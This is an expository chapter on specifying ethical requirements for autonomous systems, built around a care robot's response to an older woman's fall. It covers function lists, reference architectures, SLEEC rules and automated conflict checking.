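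Asking about obstacles also helps identify functions. In the fall example, the television might drown out the robot's question, the woman might not be wearing her hearing aid, or she might be unconscious. The robot therefore needs to distinguish "no" from no answer, a function that is not included in any of the nine needs.

### Merging duplicates without losing their sources

When a team asks five questions about nine needs, many of the answers recur. Detecting a person on the floor comes up under timely help, privacy in the bathroom, and the worry that too many questions will undermine the woman's confidence. The team should write this function once but record all three sources, because each sets a different standard. The detector must be sensitive enough for timely help, but it must not react whenever she kneels, which could undermine her confidence, or store bathroom images, which would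 violate her privacy. An engineer who saw only the first source might make the detector so sensitive that the robot kept interrupting her with questions.

Other functions should stay separate even though they look like duplicates. The robot has to remember a refusal in order to obey it, and it also has to keep a record of the fall that the woman can view, correct and delete. If one log entry held both and she deleted it out of embarrassment, the refusal would be lost too. Her daughter might then learn from a weekly summary based on movement data that her mother had spent forty minutes on the hall floor.

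Some needs, such as a response within a stated time, limit functions already on the list instead of adding new ones. "The woman's interests count even if her daughter bought the robot" sounds too vague to build, but it adds a function once someone asks who may change the settings.

Each function then gets an identifier, a source and an acceptance test, which is a check agreed in advance that decides whether the team accepts the finished function. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* recommends tracing hazards and safety requirements forward as well, to the part of the architecture that enforces each constraint. For the fall, the merged list might look like this:

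| ID | Function | Source need | Place in the loop | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Detect a person on the floor | Timely help; bathroom privacy; confidence | Monitor | The robot detects staged falls in every room, ignores kneeling, and stores or sends no bathroom images. |
| F2 | Distinguish a refusal, a request for help and silence | Equal understanding of voices | Monitor | Speakers answer in their own words, and error rates between groups differ by no more than an agreed margin. |
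| F3 | Keep a refusal with its scope and expiry | Equal understanding of voices | Knowledge | The refusal still holds after the woman deletes the fall from her record. |
| F4 | Judge whether the conditions for an emergency call are met | Timely help; advance warning | Analyse | The robot agrees with nurses on every scripted case that they marked as urgent. |
| F5 | Check outgoing messages against the law and her wishes | Equal understanding of voices | Plan | After a refusal, testers find no trace of the fall in the daughter's weekly summary. |
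| F6 | Choose between waiting, asking again and calling | Timely help; confidence | Plan | The robot repeats its question no more often than agreed. |
| F7 | Ask the woman whether she wants help, and place calls | Timely help; response time | Execute | The first question comes within ten seconds of the fall. |
| F8 | Explain before first use when it will call despite a refusal | Advance warning | Execute | Users can afterwards describe such a case in their own words. |
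| F9 | Show, correct and delete the record of a fall | Control of the record | Knowledge, execute | A deleted entry does not reappear in any copy. |
| F10 | Let only the woman, or someone she names, change who hears about falls | The woman's interests | Knowledge | The robot rejects the change when the daughter tries to make it without permission. |
| F11 | Stop on command | A person can stop the robot | Execute | The robot halts when anyone in the room says "stop". |

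A robot that judged every fall urgent would pass the test for F4, so the team also needs scripted cases that the nurses marked as not urgent. The test for F6 is also flawed, because a robot that never asked again would pass it.

### The reference architecture and its functions

A list drawn from one household will miss functions that household never needed. Engineers can look for gaps by comparing it with a more general list, such as the one in *A Reference Architecture for Ethical-aware Autonomous Systems*. Marco Autili, Martina De Sanctis, Paola Inverardi, Mashal Afzal Memon, Patrizio Pelliccione and Sara Pettinari wrote this paper for the *Journal of Systems and Software*, and it was also on the programme of ICSA 2026, a software architecture conference.

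Autili and colleagues analysed scientific papers, guidelines and recommendations, and laws and regulations, and used their findings to build the architecture. They then interviewed experts to evaluate the results. They also tested the architecture on two scenarios, one with body sensors and one with an assistive robot. Starting from documents makes sense for a list that has to serve many kinds of system, since no round of interviews could represent all their users. However, documents contain only the concerns their writers thought of, and the writers may miss some, such as the harm caused by delays in stroke care.

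The architecture extends MAPE-K to "E-MAPE-K", where the E stands for "ethical". A new component, the Ethic Connector, manages ethical profiles (stored descriptions of people's ethical preferences), mediates decisions through negotiation, and handles explanation. The paper's public summary names the functions in the table below but does not list the requirements behind them or assign each function to a single step, so their placement in the table is partly inferred. The last column applies each function to the fall.

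| Function | Likely place in the loop | In the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring changes in context | Monitor | The robot notices that the woman's speech is slurring. |
| Managing ethical profiles | Ethic Connector and knowledge | It stores her wish for ten minutes to get up by herself. |
| Compliance checking | Analyse and plan | It rules out a message that privacy law forbids. |
| Ethical reasoning | Analyse and plan | It weighs her refusal against signs of injury. |
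| Ethics-driven negotiation | Ethic Connector and plan | It looks for an arrangement that mother and daughter both accept. |
| Autonomy adjustment | Plan and execute | It passes the decision to a nurse. |
| Explainability | Ethic Connector, using information from every step | It explains why it did not ring anyone. |

Autonomy adjustment is probably the least familiar of these. SWEN Research Group's *HALO* project (2023–2025), for example, proposes a "software exoskeleton" through which users express moral preferences, such as privacy or dignity, and control how autonomy is divided among AI components, software agents and people. With such a system, the woman could let the robot decide when to offer help but keep every decision about her daughter to herself.

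The comparison reveals gaps in the fall list. F8 explains the robot's policy in advance, but no function explains a particular decision afterwards, and none passes a decision to a person. The team could add these as F12 and F13 and cite the reference architecture as their source. Whether to add negotiation is harder to decide. If the law already gives the woman control over her health information, the robot shouldn't bargain with her daughter about it, although it might help them agree on a routine for minor stumbles. Stopping on command and deleting a record are on the fall list but not among the functions in the paper's summary. A general list is therefore useful for finding gaps, but it can't replace deriving functions from needs.

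The alternative to this architecture is a separate enforcer loop. In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues describe a monitor that turns sensor data into higher-level conditions, an enforcer that works out obligations from those conditions, and an executor that turns the obligations into commands. They report that only the monitor and the executor need to communicate with the robot. A team moving this design to a different robot would mainly have to rewrite those two parts, whereas the reference architecture puts ethical work into every step. Neither design can make up for a function that is missing from the monitor, so a rule about slurred speech will never apply if the robot cannot detect it.

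F3 and F10 specify how the robot stores a wish but not what the wish is, so they are small examples of the meta-requirements Autili and colleagues propose in their paper on runtime ethics.

### Earlier lists

Philosophers and engineers had been listing the abilities of a moral machine well before this, usually to decide what would count as one. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn discusses care systems similar to the fall robot and asks whether such a system should inform relatives or a medical service when someone has not moved for a while, and how long it should wait before doing so.

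Her first conditions apply to any agent. It must be able to affect its environment and be affected by it, act without anyone directly controlling it, and reason about its domain. A moral agent must also act from moral reasons. In the theory she takes from David Hume, a reason combines a belief with a "pro-attitude", an attitude that something ought to be brought about. For the fall robot, the belief might be that the woman has refused a call, and the pro-attitude might be that people should decide who knows about their health.

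A programmer could write "if she refuses, do not call" without representing the value behind the rule. The robot would then handle the refusal correctly but would have no basis for responding when the daughter asked for the bathroom camera's footage. If the robot stored the value separately from the facts, it could apply that value to both cases. Misselhorn's conditions therefore suggest that "represent" should cover values as well as events.

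Wiegel's SophoLab project tried to build artificial moral agents in software. *Building blocks for artificial moral agents* describes two main components, the belief-desire-intention model and a logic for stating what an agent ought to do, what it knows and what it does. The project implemented its agents in JACK, a programming language for agents, and reported encouraging first results along with large hurdles. The paper's summary mentions a set of requirements but doesn't list them, so readers have to infer the agents' functions from these components.

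In *Robots*, Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü work at what they call the macro level, where an organisation decides what sort of requirements its products should have. In their view, a machine's ethical competence should match its intelligence and application. A program that trades stocks needs the norms of trading, not all of human morality. An adaptive robot should notice and avoid risks and learn from experience. Its developers should work in repeated cycles, because some behaviour emerges only in real situations.

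Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü also want machines to take "functional responsibility" for their actions. The classical objection is that praise and blame mean nothing to a machine, and that it lacks the mental states, such as intentions, that moral responsibility requires. They reply that people also infer one another's intentions from behaviour. They add that responsibility in a large organisation is spread over a network, in which a machine can have a role without relieving anyone else of theirs. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a 2024 preprint, also proposes a functionalist view of delegation. A requirements engineer cannot test "the robot shall be responsible", but can test whether the system records which person set which limit and which component acted on it.

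The psychologist Bertram Malle and the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz based their 2014 framework on human moral competence. It consists of a system of norms with the language to express them, moral cognition and affect, moral decision-making and action, and moral communication.

The table compares the reference architecture with all the lists except Malle and Scheutz's. "Not named" means only that an account does not list the function among its conditions or components.

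| Function | Autili and colleagues | SophoLab | Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü | Misselhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take in the situation | Yes | Yes, as beliefs | Yes, by noticing risks | Yes, through interaction |
| Reason from norms or values | Yes | Yes, in a logic of obligation | Yes, to a degree that suits the machine | Yes, from moral reasons |
| Learn or adapt | Yes, to contexts and preferences | Not named | Yes, from experience | Optional, as a higher degree of autonomy |
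| Take functional responsibility | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Check compliance with the law | Yes | Not named | Partly, through the norms of a domain | Not named |
| Keep individual users' ethical preferences | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Negotiate | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Adjust its own autonomy | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Explain its decisions | Yes | Not named | Not named | Not named |

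All four lists include ways to take in a situation and to reason from norms or values. Most of the reference architecture's additions concern other people, who have their own laws, preferences and disagreements and may want an explanation. Malle and Scheutz's moral communication overlaps with some of these additions. The lists probably differ because they were meant to answer different questions. A family would find it hard to live with a machine that never explained itself, even though such a machine could meet Misselhorn's conditions.

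### Should the function be in the machine at all?

All these lists are based on the assumption that ethical functions belong in the machine. But in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins criticised six reasons that researchers give for building artificial moral agents, meaning machines that make moral decisions and act on them. The reasons are that such machines are inevitable, will prevent harm, are necessary for public trust, will prevent immoral use, will reason better than people do, and will teach us about human morality as we build them.

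Much of the dispute concerns their distinction between being in a morally charged situation and being delegated a moral role. Their example is Corti, a system that advises a person on the risk that a caller is having a heart attack. A life may depend on its advice, but the person it advises makes the final decision. By the same reasoning, the fall robot doesn't need to make moral decisions just because it works where moral decisions arise.

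*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) answers the six reasons one by one, in separate contributions that often disagree. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson accept the distinction but deny that they want a machine to take over the human's role in the Corti case. They would keep a human in the loop where people disagree about the ethics. They consider it inevitable that autonomous machines will act in ethically significant ways, so somebody has to work out how those machines should behave.

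Ben Byford objects that a person often cannot decide in time. He praises Corti as an example of people and machines working together, but points out that the passenger in an autonomous car may not be alert enough to take over. His objection is convincing for a car, where a decision may take less than a second. After a fall, there are usually minutes to decide, so a person could make the decision in many cases if the woman agreed to involve one.

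Adam Poulsen, writing about care robots, doesn't think that artificial moral agents are inevitable, but he expects the shortage of caregivers to make them necessary. He argues that good care depends on what the individual patient values, and that a robot that cannot take this into account may do damage, for example by failing to see that an older person needs company. He would limit the robot's moral freedom to predetermined situations and exclude surgical robots, because a patient could be hurt if ethical decisions disrupted an operation. His argument shows that a care robot needs access to the patient's values. It is less clear that the robot must reason from them, since it could instead follow preferences that the patient and a nurse had set together.

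Fabio Fossa's reply offers a test that engineers can apply to each function. He argues that whether an autonomous machine takes on a moral role depends on the task. Automating a task creates no need for a moral machine unless the task requires moral agency when a human does it, in which case automating the whole task also hands its moral part to the machine.

Not all the contributors want artificial moral agents to be used. Alan Winfield regards them as a scientific project for modelling moral behaviour and is sceptical about using them in the real world. The contributors agree that the research has considerable value, but that is a much weaker claim than saying a particular product should include ethical reasoning.

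A human carer who found the woman on the floor would need moral judgement to decide whether to ring her daughter. By Fossa's test, a team that automates the whole response to a fall therefore either leaves a moral decision to the robot or makes that decision in advance. The team can avoid this in two ways.

One option is to narrow the task. The robot could detect the fall, ask whether the woman wants help, and bring her the telephone. It would call by itself only if she asked it to or failed to respond for a set time. The robot would then no longer need to judge how badly she is hurt, and if it also had no way to contact the daughter, F5 would have much less to check. However, a woman who is lucid but bleeding internally might refuse help, and the robot would do nothing more. The daughter may also have bought the robot because she wanted to hear about falls.

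Or the team can leave the decision to a person. A nurse on call could make it, as in the Corti example, but only if the woman had agreed to let the robot inform the nurse. The woman could also decide herself, before any fall, with her doctor or a friend. The robot would then only have to recognise whether the present case is one she described. Her instructions won't cover every case. She may have said "call if I can't get up within ten minutes" and be halfway to her feet when the time runs out, or she may have changed her mind.

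Either way, most of the list stays the same. Even a robot that only brings the telephone has to detect the fall, understand the answer, protect the record and stop on command. The critique mainly affects F4 and F6, where the robot judges urgency and chooses a response. A cautious team could restrict both to conditions the woman has approved in advance and a short list of permitted responses. This is close to Poulsen's limited moral freedom. The team should also record, beside these two entries, who allowed the robot to make the choice and which alternatives they rejected.

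## Writing ethical rules precisely and finding their conflicts

Function F6 on the fall robot's list is to choose between waiting, asking again and calling, but the list does not specify when each choice is right. Engineers can settle this with rules, but a nurse, a lawyer and a daughter will each contribute rules for their own reasons, and some will conflict. If the team writes the rules in a language with fixed meanings, software can look for conflicts before anyone builds the robot.

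### From a principle to a rule

A machine cannot directly check whether it is following a principle such as dignity. In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) show how to derive several rules for a care robot from dignity. As a legal norm, dignity requires the robot to keep sensitive information confidential unless the user permits disclosure. As an ethical norm, it requires the robot to let users do things for themselves if they prefer, such as making tea. Both rules would matter after the fall, when the woman may want to keep the news from her daughter and get up by herself.

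Townsend and colleagues propose a process with five stages, which they illustrate with a robot that helps people dress at home:

1. The team lists the principles that matter in the setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and non-maleficence, and leave them unranked. They add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources. For the dressing robot, these include autonomy and privacy.
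2. The team finds a proxy for each principle and matches it to something the robot can do. Giving instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can recognise speech. This yields a preliminary rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. People from different fields look for concerns that the rule raises. Here, someone outside might see the user half dressed.
4. The team identifies the conflict, in this case between autonomy and privacy, and judges which principle matters more in this setting.
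5. The team writes its judgement into the rule as an exception, assesses how the new rule affects each principle, and returns to stage 3.

On the first pass, the researchers decided that the robot should keep the curtains closed if the user is undressed, and tell her why. On the second, they noticed that this refusal might upset her badly, so they added another exception: the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed.

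That last exception is debatable, because a person who is both undressed and distressed may not be better off in front of an open window, and a human carer would probably offer her a dressing gown first. The exception also requires the robot to recognise distress, and Townsend and colleagues point out that emotion recognition may create a legal duty to tell the user about it. Still, the process produces a rule specific enough for a nurse to object to, unlike "respect dignity". The researchers call their work a proof of concept and accept that nobody can list every exception. They would stop when another round no longer makes the team more confident in the rule, and they expect some moral conflicts to remain unresolved.

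### The rule language

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing such rules. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped develop the language and preferred it to an "if-then-else" format because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read in it.

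The writer first defines the terms. An event is something that happens at a moment, such as a fall or a telephone call, and its name starts with a capital letter. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time, such as whether someone is nearby. Its name starts with a small letter, and its value can be true or false, a number, or a point on a scale. A constant is a fixed value, such as a deadline, which the team can leave unset until it installs the robot.

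The writer then builds rules from these parts:

| Part | Form | Example for the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | when + event | when UserFallen |
| Condition (optional) | and + test of a measure | and userAlone |
| Response | then + event, or then not + event | then InformDaughter |
| Time limit | within + duration | within 5 minutes |
| Fallback if the time runs out | otherwise + response | otherwise CallNurse |
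| Exception clause | unless + test of a measure, with or without a new response | unless userRefuses then AskAgain |

A ban must have a time limit, because otherwise a single event could disable an action for good. Exceptions, which researchers call "defeaters", can follow one another. Getir Yaman and colleagues give this rule for a firefighting drone:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
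  unless temperature > 35
```

The drone normally sounds an alarm when it starts filming. If someone is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm would be antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, there is probably a fire, and the rule's last exception applies whether or not anyone is nearby. That exception specifies no response, so the drone may film without sounding the alarm or flying home.

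### Two rules that clash

The daughter's request and the woman's refusal might become these two rules:

```
Rule 1  when UserFallen then InformDaughter within 5 minutes
Rule 2  when UserRefuses then not InformDaughter within 60 minutes
```

The engineer had to make two choices to write Rule 2. The first was the hour, which the language requires although nobody asked for it. The second was to name the daughter, although the woman had said "nobody". Covering everyone would require a similar ban for each person the robot can contact. A single event called TellSomeone would be shorter, but the software treats events with different names as unrelated. It would not detect a conflict between "inform the daughter" and "tell no one" unless the engineer added a rule linking the two events.

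Each rule makes sense by itself, and the robot can often obey both. The trouble arises in a run of events like this one:

| Time | Event | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The woman falls. | The robot must inform the daughter by 10:05. | Does not apply yet. |
| 10:01 | She refuses. | The duty still stands. | The robot must not inform the daughter until 11:01. |
| 10:05 | The deadline arrives. | Broken if the robot has not informed the daughter. | Broken if it has done so since 10:01. |

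From 10:01, the robot cannot avoid breaking a rule. Two rules conflict if some possible sequence of events makes it impossible to obey both. A robot that rang the daughter at 10:00, before the woman could speak, would obey both. The two rules therefore favour a robot that doesn't wait for her answer, which neither she nor the engineer intended.

A rule is redundant if obeying the others guarantees that the robot obeys it. If someone added "inform the daughter within ten minutes of a fall", Rule 1 would make it redundant. The extra rule would do no harm at first. But if the household later extended the limit in Rule 1 to half an hour and forgot the added rule, the robot would still have to inform the daughter within ten minutes.

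### How software finds the problems

Getir Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a system by the sequences of events it allows. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. A program called FDR then explores the possible sequences to find pairs of rules that conflict or make each other redundant. SLEECVAL, a 2023 tool by Getir Yaman and others, also gives the user a counterexample that shows the problem. The researchers applied the 2025 framework to the firefighting drone and a dressing robot, using rules that lawyers and ethicists had helped identify.

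Comparing rules in pairs misses problems that arise from three or more. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, therefore examine the whole set at once. They translate each rule into logic. Rule 1, for instance, becomes:

∀ fall f, ∃ message m to the daughter: time(f) ≤ time(m) ≤ time(f) + 5 minutes

That is, for every fall there is a message to the daughter no more than five minutes later. A program called a satisfiability checker then tries to construct a run of events that meets a given set of such formulas, or proves that none exists. If L(Rules) stands for all the runs that obey every rule, the method looks for five kinds of problem:

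| Problem | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Without rule r, the set still permits exactly the same runs. | L(Rules without r) ⊆ L(Rules) |
| Vacuous conflict | Whenever rule r applies, the system must break some rule. | No run in L(Rules) triggers r |
| Situational conflict | Rule r applies without trouble in some situations but not in others. | Some partial run triggers r and breaks no rule so far, but has no continuation in L(Rules) |
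| Over-restrictiveness | The rules make a desired behaviour p impossible. | L(Rules) ∩ L(p) = ∅ |
| Insufficiency | The rules permit an undesired behaviour c. | L(Rules) ∩ L(c) ≠ ∅ |

In one of their examples, which also concerns a fall, a robot must call support within ten minutes of the fall and leave the user within fifteen minutes of that call. The rules don't conflict, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If the designers want it to stay with the user for at least half an hour, the rules are over-restrictive. The software can detect this only if someone has recorded the half-hour stay as a purpose.

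Situational conflicts are the hardest to find, because the software has to show that every continuation of a run fails. Feng and colleagues simplify the search by looking for a required action that is banned for all the time left to do it, as the daughter's message was between 10:01 and 10:05. This finds many situational conflicts but not all, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

The closest published case to the fall example is ALMI, a prototype robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare the two methods. The robot must call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person does not assent. In that case, it must not call for four minutes (the paper's text says three). It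 must also call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. The pairwise check shows that these rules conflict if the alarm sounds shortly after someone refuses help.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict but weakens the refusal in every fall, with or without smoke, because after that minute the rule neither forbids nor requires a call. An exception for smoke would protect the person from the fire and leave the refusal intact otherwise.

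Checking the whole set of rules revealed a more serious problem. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the original rule prevented the robot from calling for help for the people who most needed it. The researchers changed the exception to apply only if the person is responsive, so the robot now also needs to detect responsiveness. F2 on the fall robot's list serves the same purpose.

Once engineers have fixed any problems in the rules, they can use tock-CSP to verify a design against them. Calinescu and colleagues describe an ALMI design in which the robot finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The software found a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and five units of time pass before the robot calls for help. The limit was four, so the engineers would have to revise the design.

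### What the checks found in nine projects

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 233 rules, containing 111 exceptions, from nine projects, including a drone that detects tree diseases, a hospital triage system and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams, and each team reviewed its rules by hand before the software examined them.

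The software took less than a minute per project. It found no vacuous conflicts, probably because of the manual review, but found 20 situational conflicts, eight redundancies, two cases of over-restrictiveness and 38 of insufficiency. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The software also raised six concerns that the teams dismissed as spurious, because the descriptions of the undesired behaviour were too broad.

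Each situational conflict involved only two or three rules and depended on two or three measures out of 20 or more, which may explain why careful readers had missed them. More than half of the problems were gaps, where the rules allowed something the team did not want, so about 60% of the repairs added a rule. Some gaps led to long discussions, for example over whether it is a problem if patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health.

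These results are good evidence that manual review is not enough, but weaker evidence that the software helps ordinary teams, because the people who wrote the rules also co-wrote the paper. Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the co-authors who developed the method, but the study had no comparison group. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) later improved the tool's interface and its explanations of problems, and tried out both changes with four people from different disciplines.

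### Repairing the fall rules

The obvious repair for the fall is an exception for signs of an emergency:

```
Rule 2  when UserRefuses then not InformDaughter within 60 minutes
          unless emergencySigns
```

If the woman's speech is slurred when she refuses, Rule 2 no longer applies, and the robot informs her daughter under Rule 1. But if she is only bruised, the two rules conflict as before. Rule 1 needs an exception too, but "unless userRefuses" doesn't work, because Feng and colleagues define an exception as counting only if it is true at the moment of the trigger. The trigger is the fall, and at that moment the woman hasn't refused anything.

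The robot therefore has to ask first, and the duty to inform the daughter has to start from the answer:

```
Rule 1  when UserFallen then AskUser within 1 minutes
Rule 2  when AnswerChecked then InformDaughter within 3 minutes
          unless userRefuses then not InformDaughter within 60 minutes
          unless emergencySigns then CallAmbulance within 1 minutes
```

AnswerChecked occurs when the robot has heard a reply or waited one minute for one. If the woman agrees or says nothing, and there are no signs of an emergency, the robot tells her daughter within five minutes of the fall. If she refuses, the robot tells her daughter nothing for an hour. If there are signs of an emergency, it calls an ambulance whatever she has said.

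This resolves the original conflict, but the rule can now conflict with itself if she falls twice. Suppose she refuses at 10:02, falls again at 10:30, and this time says "yes, ring her". The robot must now inform her daughter by 10:35, but the earlier refusal forbids this until 11:02, even though the woman has plainly changed her mind.

The fixed hour causes this problem, because a person's refusal has no set length. A newer version of the language may help. In *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) define the meaning of SLEEC rules with abstract state machines. Such a machine has a set of current values and instructions of the form "if this condition holds, change these values". They use it to detect conflicts and redundancies, and they extend the language with delayed responses and an "unless–until" clause,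 which suspends a rule temporarily. With this clause, the household could suspend the duty to inform the daughter until the woman withdraws her refusal or falls again. Engineers can also run the finished model directly, and De Sanctis and colleagues provide one for their rehabilitation robot.

The repair still leaves several decisions to people. Nobody has defined an emergency sign, so it is unclear whether slurred speech or a bruised hip would count. The robot looks for signs only when it checks the answer, so no rule applies if the woman's speech begins to slur twenty minutes later. In an emergency, the last exception replaces the one before it, so the robot is allowed, but not required, to tell the daughter about the fall, even though the woman may well have wanted an ambulance without her daughter knowing.

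### Tracing rules back to goals

When two rules conflict, the people repairing them need to know the purpose of each rule, which the rule text does not record. Silva Junior and colleagues propose to supply it by deriving the rules from goals. Their model contains normative goals, such as patient consent; functional goals, which describe what the system is for; and adaptation goals, which describe how it should adjust when something changes. Software translates the tasks under each goal into SLEEC rules. A typical task yields rules for starting it, carrying it out within a time limit and reporting success or failure, plus a ban on continuing if an obstacle occurs.

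In their body-sensor network, the checks found that two rules conflict when a patient changes from full to partial consent during outdoor monitoring. One requires the system to be tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors within 300 seconds of starting the task. The other forbids this tracking once the new consent settings are in place. Because each rule was linked to a task and a goal, the researchers could see that the functional goal of monitoring clashed with the adaptation goal of adjusting to the patient's consent.

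They then held a negotiation session with two requirements experts and the network's engineer. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system, so the sensors had to stay on. The participants agreed to anonymise the data and change how the network transmits it whenever a patient gives only partial consent. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after such a change, and the software generated a new set of rules.

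The method worked as intended by exposing the conflict and giving people enough information to discuss it. The outcome is less reassuring, because no patient took part and the participants compromised on the patient's wishes. Someone who withdrew consent to outdoor tracking would still be wearing sensors that collect data outdoors. The paper mentions another strategy, continuing to collect data but suspending their use, which might have been closer to what the patient had asked for. Silva Junior and colleagues hold that hard ethics is not negotiable, so if the law requires consent for collecting the data, the participants had no authority to make this compromise. A single session on one system cannot show how often such negotiations end this way, but it does suggest that the people whose consent is at issue should be present.

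### Errors that the checks cannot find

The easiest way to remove the conflict from the original fall rules is to delete the rule about the woman's refusal. The robot would then report every fall to her daughter, and the software would find nothing wrong, because it compares rules with one another and with the purposes and concerns people have written down. A rule that wrongs the woman can pass every check, so someone who knows her or the setting has to object to it. This is one reason to have experts review the rules.

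Similarly, the test for insufficiency can reveal missing rules only if someone has described the behaviour to avoid. If the team lists a leak through the daughter's weekly summary as a concern, the software will show that the rules allow it, but if nobody thinks of the summary, the software will not report the leak. The team therefore still needs guide words and workshops. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules.

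The checks also assume that the robot can tell whether the conditions in its rules hold. In the rule language, a measure always has an immediate answer. A thermometer reading is fairly reliable, but Getir Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may have to infer a person's distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The software checks runs in which emergencySigns is true and runs in which it is false, but not a run in which the woman is bleeding internally while the robot registers no signs. A design that leaves her on the floor in that case could therefore pass verification.

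This is difficult partly because such conditions are rarely just true or false. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. Slightly slurred speech might then count as an emergency to degree 0.4, and slurred speech with a drooping face to degree 0.9. This is closer to how a nurse would think. But someone still has to choose the degree at which the robot calls an ambulance, and lowering that threshold means missing fewer injuries but overriding more refusals.

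Sometimes no threshold will be acceptable, for instance if the robot cannot tell a confused refusal from a lucid one. The team can then look for a better sensor or change the rule so that it doesn't depend on the distinction. If neither is possible, Calinescu and colleagues say the team should cancel the project, which they regard as a positive outcome of the process.

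## Specifying how the system judges a situation and chooses an action

The repaired rules for the fall depend on a condition, emergencySigns, that is not yet defined, and they give the robot no guidance when every option breaks some rule. To fill these gaps, engineers must specify four functions, which refine F4 to F6 on the fall robot's list. The table gives a sample requirement and test for each function. The figures are invented, and a real team would set its own figures with nurses and the household.

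| Function | Sample requirement | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise that a situation is ethically relevant | Within five seconds, the robot shall flag any situation in which someone may be hurt, refuses help or asks for private information. | Actors stage 300 scenes, half of which nurses have marked as relevant. The robot flags all 150 of those and at most eight others. |
| Predict what each action would bring about | For each available action, the robot shall estimate the probability that the woman's condition gets worse within 30 minutes. | Among 200 simulated falls that the robot rates at about 10%, her condition gets worse in 10 to 30. |
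| Check actions against rules | Before it acts, the robot shall compare the action with every rule in force and withhold it if a rule forbids it. | For every combination of conditions, the result matches a list that someone other than the programmer wrote. In 99% of cases it arrives within 100 milliseconds. |
| Choose when every option breaks some rule | The robot shall choose an action that no other available action beats under the agreed priorities. | In 50 dilemmas with fixed scores, the robot picks an action that people have worked out to be among the best, whatever order the options come in. |

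### Recognising that a situation is ethically relevant

How much a system needs to detect ethical situations depends on its design. In her slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis calls a system "global" if it treats every decision as an ethical one, and "constraint-based" if a separate ethical part guides or limits the rest. A global system never has to detect an ethical situation because its ethical reasoning is always running, whereas a constraint-based system usually needs something to activate its ethical part.

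The simplest design is a list of triggers. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues describe a robot by Shim, Arkin and Pettinatti that monitors a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser. It detects how loudly the patient speaks, when the patient stands up to leave, and when the adviser asks the patient to take a medicine. It then intervenes with speech and gestures, for example to warn that the patient has reacted badly to that medicine before. Such triggers are easy to test, but they would miss a woman lying hurt and silent on the floor.

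A team can instead train a classifier on labelled scenes, or have the robot estimate the risk to a person from the context. Winfield and colleagues point out that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that the presence of a nurse changes the situation for a care robot. They consider risk and context difficult to perceive accurately, even in controlled surroundings, and Dennis lists this among her open questions.

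False alarms are easy to notice, because the robot asks a pointless question and the woman complains. A missed situation may leave no trace, because the ethical part of the software never starts and so logs nothing. The team therefore needs another way to find misses, such as asking a nurse to review a random sample of ordinary hours, if the woman agrees. Passing the test in the table gives only limited reassurance. When a system makes no errors in n independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is roughly 3/n, so a robot that flags all 150 relevant scenes could still miss about 2% of such scenes in use.

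### Predicting what each action would bring about

In the roboticist Alan Winfield's approach, the robot simulates its options before it acts. *The Computer After Me* (2014) describes the main component, an internal model, which can be a simulation of the robot and its current surroundings that runs inside the robot. In Robohub's *ethical robots some technical and ethical challenges*, the robot generates its next possible actions, tries each one in the model, evaluates the consequences for safety, and blocks the unsafe actions. Its ordinary controller then chooses among the rest. Winfield calls this mechanism a consequence engine. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu also have the robot predict what others around it will do.

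Elektor describes an experiment in which one robot stands in for a human and heads towards a hole. A second robot predicts that it can block the "human" by moving ahead and to the right, or reach its own destination by moving to the left. An ethical rule puts saving the "human" above everything else, including the second robot's own safety, so the second robot moves right.

The method had more trouble with two robots in danger at once. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, shows a run in which the rescuer dithers and saves neither, probably because it keeps recalculating the best action and its choice changes as the others move. The fall robot could also dither between asking again and calling. The team could prevent this by requiring the robot to keep to a chosen action for a minimum time, unless its predictions change by more than an agreed amount.

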